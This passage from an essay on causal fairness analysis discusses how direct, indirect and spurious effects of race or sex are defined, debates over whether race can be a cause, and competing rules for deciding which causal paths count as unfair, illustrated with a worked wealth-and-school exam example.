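Drawing a full causal diagram requires a judgement about every pair of variables, and few analysts know enough to make them all. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, propose a template called the *standard fairness model*. It sorts the variables into four groups: the attribute, the outcome, the confounders (which the attribute does not affect) and the mediators (which it may affect). Confounders can affect mediators and the outcome, and may be associated with the attribute in any way. There can be any number of confounders and mediators, including none of either.

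Berkeley is the simplest case, with department as the only mediator and no confounders. A harder case is COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend. It classified non-white people as high-risk more often than white people. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators. With this grouping, the analyst doesn't have to decide whether juvenile offences influence the degree of the charge, or how age relates to gender.

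Two people who disagree about how the mediators affect one another can still agree on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, because those depend only on how the variables are grouped. In the wealth-and-school example, an analyst who believed that good schools make families rich, and not the reverse, would still find a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of −4.8. The model assumes that no hidden variable confounds the relations between the groups, though the paper also discusses how to relax this assumption.

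Grouping the mediators combines their effects into one number. The −4.8 includes the 4 points that pass through family wealth and the 0.8 that pass through school alone. Suppose the indirect effect shrank from −4.8 to −4 over ten years. Head teachers might have stopped turning group 1 children away, or the difference in family wealth might have narrowed by a fifth while head teachers carried on as before. The grouped model gives the same result in both cases. Anyone who thinks one of these routes is acceptable and the other isn't needs a diagram that separates the mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that an analysis may have to distinguish among the indirect paths.

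Later work splits the groups of mediators and confounders further. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) allows a separate term for each mediator's share of the indirect effect and each confounder's share of the spurious effect. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) also separates each mediator, after sorting them so that causes come before their effects. This sorting requires some of the knowledge that the standard fairness model does not need.

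Even the coarse grouping can be contentious, because the analyst has to decide whether the attribute affects each variable. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition gives zip code as an example of a confounder. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, where an applicant lives is a mediator, because believers tend to move closer to religious institutions. Race can also affect where people live, for instance when landlords reject tenants because of their race. An analyst who then treats zip code as a confounder counts the consequences of that discrimination in the spurious part of the gap instead of in the effect of race.

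## Saying what is varied when race or sex is varied

An analyst who asks whether race affects where people live has to know what it would mean for someone's race to be different. The formulas for direct and indirect effects compare outcomes at A = 1 and A = 0 without specifying what that change is. This isn't a problem in the wealth-and-school example, where A is a number in invented equations. For real people, "changing race" could mean changing the name on a job application, a child's skin colour, the family she is born into or the way a whole society treats a group. These changes would have very different effects, and family wealth would play a different part in each.

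### The demand for a manipulation

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann trace the slogan "no causation without manipulation" to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, and the usual reference is a 1986 article by Holland. The slogan means that a cause has to be something that somebody could give or withhold. To say that a drug cured a patient is to compare her recovery with what would have happened if the doctor had withheld the drug. Nobody can give or withhold a person's race. On a strict reading, then, the −5.8 in the example is a gap between two groups but not the effect of anything, so it can't be split into direct and indirect effects.

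Pearl and several philosophers reject the strict reading, because people can reason about changes they cannot carry out. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but everyone understands what the experiment would look like. He thinks the real difficulty with race is isolating it, since experiments work by varying one property while the others stay the same on average. If changing a woman's race meant changing everything else about her, nobody could ask whether her race or something that goes with it led an employer to reject her.

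Changing a person's race could also mean too many different things. Weinberger discusses an imaginary experiment where doctors alter the genes of a fetus so that the child is born with a different race, understood biologically. Even if this made sense, it would be the wrong experiment for a woman an employer turned down last week. If she had lived her whole life as another race, she would probably never have applied for that job. So an analyst needs a change that is well defined and relevant to the complaint.

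### Perceptions, components and signals

Many researchers vary something narrower than race. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more calls for interviews, and a better résumé helped applicants with those names more. Social scientists widely treat such audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). But the experimenters changed only a name, and people disagree about why the results show anything about race.

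Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose to study the effect of *perceived* race, which an experimenter can vary by changing what an employer believes about an applicant. Under this proposal, the treatment occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. The analyst can safely adjust for anything that happened before then, but adjusting for something that happened later risks removing part of the effect.

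Suppose the examiner in the wealth-and-school example learns a child's group from the name on the exam paper. Swapping the names would then reveal the 1-point penalty, provided that the direct effect comes entirely from the examiner's reaction. Family wealth is a background characteristic here, because the examiner's perception does not affect it. A similar experiment on head teachers could reveal the 0.8 points that pass through school alone. Measuring the 4 points that pass through wealth would require studying the employers, landlords and lenders who perceived the race of the children's parents.

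Weinberger argues against replacing race with perceived race in a causal diagram, because an employer's perception of an applicant can explain the employer's decision but not the applicant's present qualifications. He accepts that other people's earlier perceptions may explain those qualifications.

Perceived race can also depend on variables that analysts usually treat as effects of race. In *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, St'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeisser (2026) estimated how employers use physical cues, self-identification, education and work history to classify people by race. Among people with the same skin tone, university graduates were substantially more likely to be perceived as White. If A stands for perceived race, schooling is partly a cause of A, so controlling for it removes confounding instead of blocking an indirect route.

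Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements. Researchers can expose decision-makers to a racial cue, such as a name, or study how a changeable element affects people within one group. If family wealth is one of these elements, a researcher could compare richer and poorer children in group 1 and find that each unit of wealth adds 4 points. Anyone planning grants to poor families could use this estimate, but it measures the effect of wealth and doesn't show that membership of group 1 made any family poorer.

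Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses this approach but doubts that such studies manipulate race or even its components. He suspects that they instead change the conditions under which people encounter and understand race. That seems a fair description of swapping a name, but less so of giving a grant.

Weinberger keeps race in the diagram and says that audit studies manipulate a *signal* of it. In the usual formal treatment, an intervention cuts a variable off from its ordinary causes. The experiment works because employers still read the names as they always do. If random assignment had destroyed the link between names and race in their minds, employers could not have inferred race from the names. Race can still affect wealth in Weinberger's diagram, so wealth remains a mediator, but swapping names measures only the employer's response, not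 the effect of race through wealth.

A name also signals more than race. *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination* (2023) finds that Americans widely associate names they perceive as Black with less education and lower productivity. In its hiring experiment, participants were 30 percentage points more likely to hire workers they perceived as white than workers they perceived as Black. Controlling for participants' beliefs about productivity reduced the difference to 21 points. These beliefs are mediators between perceived race and the hiring decision, so even in a well-run experiment, someone has to decide whether to count the other 9 points as part of the direct effect.

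### Reading the coefficient as a remaining gap

Epidemiologists who want to reduce disparities can avoid the question of how to change race by changing the other variables instead, as VanderWeele and Robinson (2013) suggest in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*. If an analyst controls for socioeconomic status early in life, the coefficient on race can, under suitable conditions, represent the disparity that would remain if the groups had the same early socioeconomic circumstances. If the analyst also controls for adult status, the disparity splits into a part that equalising adult status would remove and a part that would remain.

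In the example, the coefficient on A is −1.8 when the regression controls for wealth. On this reading, the gap would shrink from 5.8 points to 1.8 if families in group 1 became as wealthy as those in group 0. The analyst has to imagine a change in wealth, but not a child with a different race, and must be able to rule out unmeasured factors that affect both wealth and exam scores.

This reading also works whether or not race caused the difference in wealth, which researchers disagree about. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues note that socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder, since earlier history shaped it, while position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator. Family wealth in childhood falls between the two. VanderWeele and Robinson also consider a stronger reading, in which the coefficient represents the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural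 context. That would require treating all four as changeable, at least hypothetically, and they discuss the difficulties of doing so.

### Modularity

We predict the 1.8-point gap by replacing the equation for wealth and leaving the equations for school and exam score unchanged. This relies on *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow or equation in a causal model represents a mechanism that could change without disturbing the others. Natural direct effects rely on it too, because they assume that the examiner would treat group 1 the same way even if group membership had not affected the children's schooling.

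The modularity assumption could fail if examiners mark down group 1 because they associate it with poverty. Equalising wealth across the whole society might then weaken that association and reduce the examiners' penalty from 1 point to 0.3, leaving a gap of 1.1 points instead of 1.8. A modeller can fix this by adding a variable for examiners' beliefs, with an arrow to it from the average wealth of each group. The larger model is modular again but harder to estimate.

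A more serious failure occurs when two variables in a diagram are related conceptually rather than causally. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing an object from red to blue always means changing some shade of red to some shade of blue. No causal arrow is missing between the object's colour and its shade, because the shade is what makes the object red. An analyst who put both in one diagram and tried to separate their effects would get meaningless results.

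### The constitutive objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal diagrams of sex and race go wrong in this second way. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that the debate about whether race can be manipulated focused on the wrong problem. In her view, the practical difficulty of changing race matters much less than a mistaken idea of what race is.

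The argument starts from the difference between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes before the break. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, once bonded, are a water molecule, so they don't cause it. Causal diagrams can represent only the first kind of relation.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then consider a diagram of religion, which might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Under modularity, we could make every Catholic attend a Saturday service at a synagogue without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. This is absurd, because Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Some individual Catholics never go to Mass, and an employer could easily receive an application from one, but Mass is still part of Catholicism as a social category.

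Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same holds for sex. In Pearl's diagram of the Berkeley case, sex affects which department a person applies to. They reply that mathematics is a "male-y thing", meaning that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. In their view, these patterns are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society. If so, department choice isn't an effect of sex, and holding it fixed doesn't isolate the effect of sex "on its own".

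Their argument for treating the patterns as part of sex is a moral one. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and perhaps cruel, but her decision lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If people steered children with attached earlobes towards the humanities and away from mathematics, earlobes would gain social meaning, and there would be reason to prohibit discrimination based on them. The patterns that give sex discrimination its moral character are the ones the diagram labels indirect effects, so removing them to find the "direct effect of sex" removes the reason to worry about that effect.

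In the wealth-and-school example, if being poorer is part of what it is to belong to group 1, the 4 points that pass through wealth are not an effect of membership. The same premise undermines the 1-point direct effect, which describes how an examiner treats members of group 1 after the analyst has removed part of what makes them members of group 1.

The moral argument seems weaker than the conceptual one. Refusing insulin to a diabetic is gravely wrong because of what diabetes does to people, but it doesn't follow that those effects are part of what diabetes is. Sex discrimination could likewise be serious because of social patterns that sex has caused. The earlobe case shows that these patterns matter morally, which most users of causal diagrams would accept, but it doesn't show whether they constitute the category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence of social constructivism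 is beyond the scope of their paper.

Whether the objection applies to family wealth therefore depends on which kind of constructivism is true. Mossé and colleagues distinguish a "thin" version, in which society gives importance to race but an individual's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, from a "thick" version, in which social facts about individuals are also part of their race. One thick account includes people's employment and housing conditions. The objection probably applies to family wealth on the thick version, but not on the thin version, where wealth can be an effect of race.

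Pearl's defenders have another reply, which he first made to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. She had described a carburettor in which no part of the gas flow could change independently of the rest. Pearl answered that theorists can stipulate a change in a model even if no tool exists to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that stipulating a change doesn't help when the change destroys the object. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, for example, leaves a hydroxide ion, and observing that ion tells us little about water.

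### Why adding paths doesn't answer the critics

Lily Hu's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) argues that analysts cannot satisfy the critics by also counting some indirect effects of race as discrimination. In her example, Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school. To find out whether an employer has treated him fairly, the analyst compares him with a white counterpart, Greg. If only the direct effect counts, Greg has the same grades from the same school. If the effect through grades counts too, Greg might have a 3.9, adjusted for the racial gap at that school, or he might attend the mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, adjusted for the national gap.

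Each of these gaps is equally real, so causal facts can't determine which Greg is the right one. Hu thinks people start from a judgement about which outcomes are unfair and choose the paths to match. If the chosen paths then give the expected verdict, she says, the method has confirmed the judgement only in a trivial sense.

This argument is persuasive about where the judgements come from, but less so as a reason to stop analysing paths, because a person who calls a path unfair in one case has to explain why the same path is fair in another. Analysts can also often narrow down which Greg to compare with Jamal by specifying the change they have in mind. For example, moving Jamal to a different school differs from removing the racial gap within his present one.

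Hu's later essay for Phenomenal World, *Direct Effects* (2020), criticises the concept of a direct effect. Two analysts can agree on every causal fact about race and wages and still report different direct effects, because one treats the segregated labour market as a mediator and the other treats it as background. In the running example, the direct effect is −1.8 with wealth as the only mediator and −1 when school is added. If the analyst then adds the examiner's low expectations of group 1, and these account for the whole penalty, the direct effect is zero, even though the examiner is as prejudiced as before.

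One response is to define discrimination as the effect of racial hostility, a definition that doesn't depend on the diagram. But Hu points out that an audit study cannot observe hostility. If employers preferred applicants called Katie to applicants called Claire, nobody would conclude that they were hostile to Claires. When employers prefer Greg to Jamal, researchers infer racial hostility because of what they already know about race.

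Hu has extended the argument in an early workshop draft, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* (2026), which she describes as very rough. She argues against the belief that experts can first measure what race causes and leave moral questions until later. Suppose a company recruits through its employees' friends, and friendships are racially segregated. An analyst who holds referrals fixed treats them as separate from the effect of race, while one who lets them vary treats them as one way race affects hiring. Hu thinks data alone cannot settle which analyst is right, because the choice also reflects a view about responsibility for racial inequality. She worries that statisticians who testify about discrimination therefore gain a hidden influence over what the word means.

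Analysts could reduce that influence by reporting both numbers and describing each plainly. A court would then see, for example, that race makes no difference among people whom employees referred but a large difference among everybody who might have wanted the job. Hu doubts that non-experts could often find and challenge such choices. Her doubt is reasonable when the choices are deep in a complicated model, but an analyst can at least state this one in a sentence.

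### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues accept that social facts may partly constitute race, but argue that race can still be a cause. They think both sides have wrongly assumed that race and its constituents must appear in the same causal model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail.

An *alignment* is a function that translates values in a detailed model into values in a simpler one. One example is a bird that has learned to peck at red things. In the detailed model, the cause of pecking is a shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. In the simpler model, the cause is a colour, red or blue. The alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

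An alignment is useful only if it is *causally consistent*, which means that two procedures always give the same answer:

1. Change the shade in the detailed model, see whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the simpler model.
2. Translate the change of shade into a change of colour, make that change in the simpler model, and see whether the bird pecks.

Changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue, so the alignment passes. If the bird had learned to peck only at crimson things, the alignment would fail, because the effect of changing an object from blue to red would depend on the shade of red.

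On this account, the constituents of race might include appearance, ancestry, name and schooling, and the alignment maps each combination of them to a race. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these features for the alignment to assign a different race. Each model has to be modular in itself, but race doesn't have to be separable from its constituents, just as red doesn't have to be separable from crimson. An audit study can then measure an effect of race by changing a name, as long as that change has about the same effect as other ways of changing race.

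The authors think this improves on the earlier proposals. If race is socially constructed, perceptions of race are just as hard to separate from perceptions of names and schooling, so replacing race with its perception leaves the same problem. Weinberger's account has to treat every such feature as a signal of race, never as part of it, which in effect assumes thin constructivism.

Causal consistency is hard to satisfy, however. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where nearly all the detailed changes have effects close to their average, and say that whether race meets this standard is largely an empirical question.

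The running example fails it if family wealth is part of group membership. Suppose people recognise group 1 by some marker, such as a name or skin colour, and the coefficients on A measure the effects of this marker. Changing the marker alone lowers a child's score by 1.8 points, while also lowering the family's wealth by 1 unit brings the total drop to 5.8 points. Both changes move a child into group 1, but no average is close to both effects.

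An analyst can still fix what a change of group includes, for instance by stipulating that it always brings the average difference in wealth with it. The three choices below all use the same equations:

| What belonging to group 1 includes | Mediators left | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker | Wealth and school | −1 | −4.8 |
| The marker and family wealth | School | −3 | −2.8 |
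| The marker, family wealth and school | None | −5.8 | None |

The framework lets us treat race as a cause, though not every variable can then be a mediator. Someone who counts wealth as part of race can study how race affects exam scores and how much of that effect passes through schools. But they cannot also treat wealth as a mediator in the simpler model, because wealth is then part of race and not an effect of it, just as crimson is a kind of red and not an effect of red. The detailed model can still show the effects of wealth as one feature among several.

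Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that moral choices remain. Someone has to decide which features belong to race, how to combine their unequal effects, how much inconsistency to tolerate and whom to compare. There may be few Black applicants with the exact résumé that an experimenter wrote for Greg, so an auditor may learn little about most Black applicants from the comparison. An auditor who believes that Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates still has a good reason to make it. But to conclude that an employer does *not* discriminate, the auditor would have to assume that no other comparison matters.

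They use an example of an in-person audit to show that a feature can be held fixed and still be part of the category. A man and a woman apply for the same job, both wearing skirts. In a single-level model, holding dress fixed implies that dress isn't part of gender, which is odd, since the skirt matters only because people expect men and women to dress differently. With a two-level model, the auditor can treat dress as part of gender and still compare women who conform to those expectations with men who don't.

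The framework also lets the critics state their own question, which is how an employer would have treated an applicant if society had constructed race differently. This differs from asking how the employer would have treated her if she were of a different race, because it involves changing the alignment itself. In the example, the critics would ask how group 1 children would fare if belonging to their group were no longer related to being poor.

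### What survives on each view

If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right about wealth and schooling, experiments on decision-makers remain useful. Hu accepts that worse treatment of Jamal than of an identical Greg is evidence of discrimination, but she denies that discrimination consists in that difference, so a direct effect of zero would no longer be enough to show that an employer does not discriminate. Researchers could also still study small changes within a group. Grants to a few hundred families in group 1 would hardly alter what it means to belong to the group, and the 4 points per unit of wealth would still be a sensible prediction for their children.

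The critics' argument most undermines statements that divide responsibility between race and wealth. Hu's example is the claim that some percentage of police killings of Black people is due to the racial wealth gap and not to race itself. If lower wealth is part of what race is in the United States, there is no such division to measure. Regression coefficients would still describe how groups compare at equal levels of wealth, but they could not show how much of a disparity is due to race itself.

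If Weinberger or the thin constructivists are right, the natural and path-specific effects keep their meaning, and the −1, −4 and −0.8 in the example are all effects of group membership. The direct effect still depends on which mediators the analyst includes, since Hu's point about the segregated labour market doesn't rely on any theory of what race is. More cautiously, Tolbert argues in *Causal agnosticism about race* (2024) that race often violates the conditions for inferring causation, and that it is reasonable to withhold judgement. One condition is that both groups contain comparable people, who may be scarce where race and socioeconomic status are closely correlated.

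VanderWeele and Robinson's reading holds up comparatively well on every view, because it doesn't require race to be a cause. A government can ask what gap would remain if it equalised family wealth, regardless of whether wealth is an effect of race, a part of it or a product of the same history. The critics' objection still casts doubt on the forecast, because a society without a racial wealth gap might treat race so differently that the 1.8 points estimated from today's data would be a poor guide to it. This doubt is greater for larger reforms.

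## Deciding which paths count as unfair

In the wealth-and-school example, group 1 loses 1 point directly, 2 through wealth alone, 0.8 through school alone and 2 through wealth and then school. Even an analyst who has settled what a change of group means and trusts every number can't tell from these figures which losses are unfair. The 0.8 points would be the same whether head teachers rejected group 1 children or their parents declined places at distant schools, and most people would judge those cases very differently.

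### What the data leave open

People who agree on the ethics may still be unable to apply their judgement, because they can't always tell from data which causal arrows exist. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). They call a variable *resolving* if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Any other variable exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if the attribute influences it along a path that no resolving variable blocks.

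The theorem states that, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, the features and the outcome can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of values, which is all that even unlimited data on these variables could show. The proof uses two causal diagrams that can generate the same joint distribution, although the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

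A variation on the wealth-and-school example works the same way. Suppose that school quality is resolving and wealth isn't, that a lender bases its predictions on wealth, and that all errors follow a normal distribution. Compare two societies:

- School first: S = −1·A + an error with variance 1, and W = 0.5·S + an error with variance 0.75
- Wealth first: W = −0.5·A + an error with variance 1, and S = 0.5·W − 0.75·A + an error with variance 0.75

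In the school-first society, group membership affects wealth only through schooling, the resolving variable, so the path is blocked and the lender's predictions pass. In the wealth-first society, the predictions fail because group membership lowers wealth directly. Yet nobody could tell the two societies apart from the data alone. In both, group 1 averages half a unit less wealth and 1 unit less schooling, and the spread of each variable and the correlation between them within each group are the same in the two societies.

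This requires a coincidence. In the wealth-first society, the numbers on the arrows happen to balance, so people with equally good schooling are equally wealthy on average whatever their group. Many analysts assume that such coincidences don't occur, which is called *faithfulness*. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that analysts can detect unresolved discrimination from data under conditions like this, but argue that exact balance arises naturally when engineers design predictors.

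Ruling out coincidences also doesn't determine how large the effects are. With normal errors, the data from the original example would fit equally well if good schools made families richer, rather than the reverse. In that case, 0.35 of the 1-unit gap in wealth would run through school, compared with none in the original equations.

### Only the direct path, or every path

Under the narrowest rule, only the direct path is unfair. Pearl read the Berkeley case this way, accepting department choice as an explanation for the rest of the gap. In the running example, only the examiner's 1 point would be unfair, so turning children away from a school because of their group would not count as unfair.

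Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman avoid this problem in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* by judging each arrow separately. They call an unjustified direct effect a *bias*, and any direct or indirect effect that includes an unjustified link a *disparity*. If the arrow from group to school is unjustified, the examiner's bias is still 1 point, but the scores also contain a disparity of 0.8 points that began with the schools, and this disparity carries over to everything that later depends on the scores.

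Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a much stricter rule. A prediction Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for a person with group a and other features x,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every value y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this person would have received if their group had been a′ and everything that group affects had changed accordingly. In other words, the model must make the same prediction for a person as it would have made if they had belonged to another group all along.

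To apply the definition, we infer a person's background factors from their record, change their group and recalculate the other variables. Suppose a child in group 1 has W = 0 and S = 0. Her family is 1 unit richer than the average for her group, so e1 = 1, and her school is 0.2 better than her group and wealth would predict, so e2 = 0.2. With the same background factors in group 0, she would have had W = 1 and S = 0.7. A model that predicts scores as 2W + 4S gives her 0 in group 1 and 4.8 in group 0, so it isn't counterfactually fair, even though group isn't one of its inputs.

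This strictness is sometimes easy to accept. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anybody else. Counterfactual fairness rules out charging them more for a preference that, in their case, doesn't make accidents more likely.

Loans are a harder case. Suppose one group defaults more often because prejudiced employers won't hire its members. Group membership then affects default itself, so a lender that based its decisions on a perfect forecast of default would violate the rule. Kusner and colleagues accept this because they want to remove historical bias from decisions. A lender might reply that it would lose money because of the employers' prejudice.

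Strictly speaking, counterfactual fairness forbids an overall effect of the attribute, although it is usually described as forbidding every path. Two paths that cancelled exactly for every person would therefore be allowed. Kusner and colleagues also proved that a prediction based solely on variables the attribute doesn't affect is always counterfactually fair. If group membership lowers family wealth, a lender cannot simply use wealth as it stands. But if a shared history produced both, as Jackson and VanderWeele suggest for race and childhood poverty, wealth is not an effect of group membership and the lender may use it freely, even though group 1 fares just as badly.

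Kusner and colleagues answer a related objection by enlarging the set of protected attributes. They say that if a mother's race affects her child's race, the set should include the mother's race too. A history of segregation would be much harder to add because no dataset has a variable for it.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Between these extremes, Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults. From the *sceptical* viewpoint, every path from the attribute to a decision is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. From the *benevolent* viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, a variable that the attribute affects and that we think should not influence the decision. People have to judge which variables are proxies and which are resolving, because the data don't determine this.

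They test for proxy discrimination by imagining a change to the proxy, P, instead of a change to race or sex:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

R is the prediction, and do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by intervention. If the proxy is the name on an application, the distribution of predictions must be the same whichever name we put there. We then don't have to say what it would mean to change a person's race, but someone still has to choose the proxies.

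The table applies the rules to the exam-score gap of 5.8 points.

| Rule | Routes that count as unfair | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direct path is unfair | Direct | −1 |
| Every path is unfair | All four | −5.8 |
| Sceptical, with school resolving | Direct; wealth alone | −3 |
| Sceptical, with wealth resolving | Direct; school alone | −1.8 |
| Benevolent, with wealth a proxy | Wealth alone; wealth and then school | −4 |
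| Benevolent, with school a proxy | School alone; wealth and then school | −2.8 |

People who use different rules can therefore accept the same causal model but disagree about the fairness of most of the gap. The path from group through wealth and then school, which accounts for 2 points of the gap, is especially hard to classify. Someone who thinks admission to a good school reflects merit will call school a resolving variable and accept those points as fair, while someone who objects to families buying an advantage will call wealth a proxy and count them as unfair. A person could easily hold both opinions without noticing that they conflict.

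Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, consider a construction agency deciding whom to hire. An applicant's sex may affect the decision directly, or indirectly through the number of children the applicant has or the result of a strength test. They think neither sex itself nor the number of children should influence the decision, because women should not suffer in their careers for bearing children. But the work demands strength, so they allow the path through the test. The same test would be hard to defend for an accounting job. They conclude that which paths are discriminatory is a "domain specific issue", and they take human intuition as the gold standard for judging methods.

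Having children might also leave a woman with less time to train and so lower her test result. This path is acceptable if strength is labelled a resolving variable, but not if the number of children is labelled a proxy. Nabi and Shpitser classify paths instead of variables, so people can judge this one separately. Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging each path tedious in practice and think that labels on variables cover most relevant cases. That may be true of simple diagrams, but here the labels hide the choice an agency would have to defend, which is whether to treat this path as fair.

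Anyone who allows a path must also decide how much it may influence a prediction. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that a permitted path should change the prediction by the same amount as it changes the real outcome. Suppose differences in physical strength lower women's average output on a building site by 5 percent. A model could then predict 5 percent lower output for women on average because of strength, but not 15 percent lower.

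The choice between the sceptical and benevolent viewpoints matters most for mediators that nobody has thought to examine. A sceptic treats their influence as unfair until somebody justifies it, while a benevolent judge accepts it until somebody objects. The sceptical default seems better when only the decision-maker controls the data, because the decision-maker is then the one who can justify the influence.

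### Choice under unequal means

People often call a variable resolving because they think of it as a choice. Kilbertus and colleagues, following Pearl, treat department choice at Berkeley as resolving. But if upbringing had steered women towards crowded departments, as Bickel and colleagues thought, a woman could choose freely among the departments she considered and still have had fewer options than a man.

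The economist John Roemer offers a way to handle such cases in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He divides the causes of people's success into *circumstances*, for which society doesn't hold them responsible, and *effort*, for which it does. People with the same circumstances form a *type*. Because how hard people try also depends partly on their circumstances, Roemer compares people by how their effort ranks within their own type. Opportunities are equal when people of the same rank do equally well, whatever their type.

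Suppose, in the running example, that school quality depends on how hard parents search for a good school, and that group membership is the only circumstance. School quality averages 0 in group 0 and −0.7 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A parent in group 1 who finds a school of quality 0.3 and a parent in group 0 who finds one of quality 1 are both one standard deviation above their group's average, so under Roemer's rule they have made the same effort. Comparing parents this way is equivalent to removing the group difference from the school column before making predictions. Only the variation within each group counts as choice, so school choice as a whole is not resolving.

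The philosopher Brian Barry objected that effort deserves its reward whatever caused it. If parents in one community press their children to study, the children still do the work, and on Barry's view it would be wrong to discount that work because their peers usually work hard too. By the same reasoning, parents in group 0 who searched harder for a school deserve credit for it, even if searching hard is common in their group.

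Roemer's rule also depends on how finely we divide people into types. If we add family wealth, neighbourhood and the parents' own education to the circumstances, we attribute less of the difference between people to effort. If we included every cause of a parent's persistence, we would attribute none of it to effort. Roemer leaves each society to decide which circumstances to list. His theory is useful because people must state their list to apply it, but they can still disagree about what belongs there, much as they did about resolving variables.

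Elizabeth Anderson rejects the approach more broadly in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argues that sorting misfortunes into chosen and unchosen ones requires a state to make intrusive and demeaning judgements about people's lives, and that equality should concern whether people can stand as equals in society. An admissions office could hardly find out whether a family might have moved nearer to a better school without asking questions that most families would resent.

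Part of this argument is unnecessary for children, because they rarely choose their schools. Even if a family chose entirely freely, its choice was a circumstance for the child who sat the exam. A graduate applicant to a crowded department at Berkeley had much more say. The case for treating department choice as a resolving variable is therefore stronger than the case for school quality, although both occupy the same place in a causal diagram.

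### Disadvantages the decision-maker did not create

A university that admits students by exam score passes on the whole 5.8-point gap without creating any of it. On one view, the university is responsible only for any disparity it adds. It can't make families richer, and if it favours group 1 to compensate for what landlords and employers did, it will reject other applicants who did nothing wrong. But if every institution is responsible only for the disparity it adds, no institution along the way is responsible for the 4 points that pass through wealth.

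Traag and Waltman separate the question of whether a disparity is unfair from the question of who is responsible for it. They point out that people aren't accountable for the effect their gender or race has on a decision. In their account of redlining, a refusal to insure certain neighbourhoods may involve several unjustified links. The insurer may be wrong to use postcodes at all, and somebody else may have kept people of one race out of the better neighbourhoods. Even if the use of postcodes were justified, the racial disparity in insurance would still be unfair, but the insurer would no longer be its source.

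Whether the path through wealth is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the decision. It could be acceptable in an exam that certifies surgeons, because a candidate's present skill is what counts and patients have good reason to want the 4.8 indirect points left in. It could be unacceptable if a university wants the students who will learn the most. A child from group 1 who scores the same as a child from group 0 has usually overcome more to do so, and may have more to gain from good teaching.

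In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study disadvantage without always starting from group membership. They define a *social determinant* as a feature of people's surroundings, such as the quality of local schools or access to hospitals, that directly influences their attributes. They note that causal fairness studies and widely used datasets usually leave out addresses, so those studies cannot detect the influence of place.

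In the running example, a child in group 0 whose family is 1 unit poorer than the group average scores 4 points lower than the average child in her group. The average child in group 1 also loses 4 points through family wealth. Any rule about the effects of A can protect only the child in group 1. If we called wealth a proxy, the test for proxy discrimination would protect both children, because it would rule out any overall influence of wealth on the prediction.

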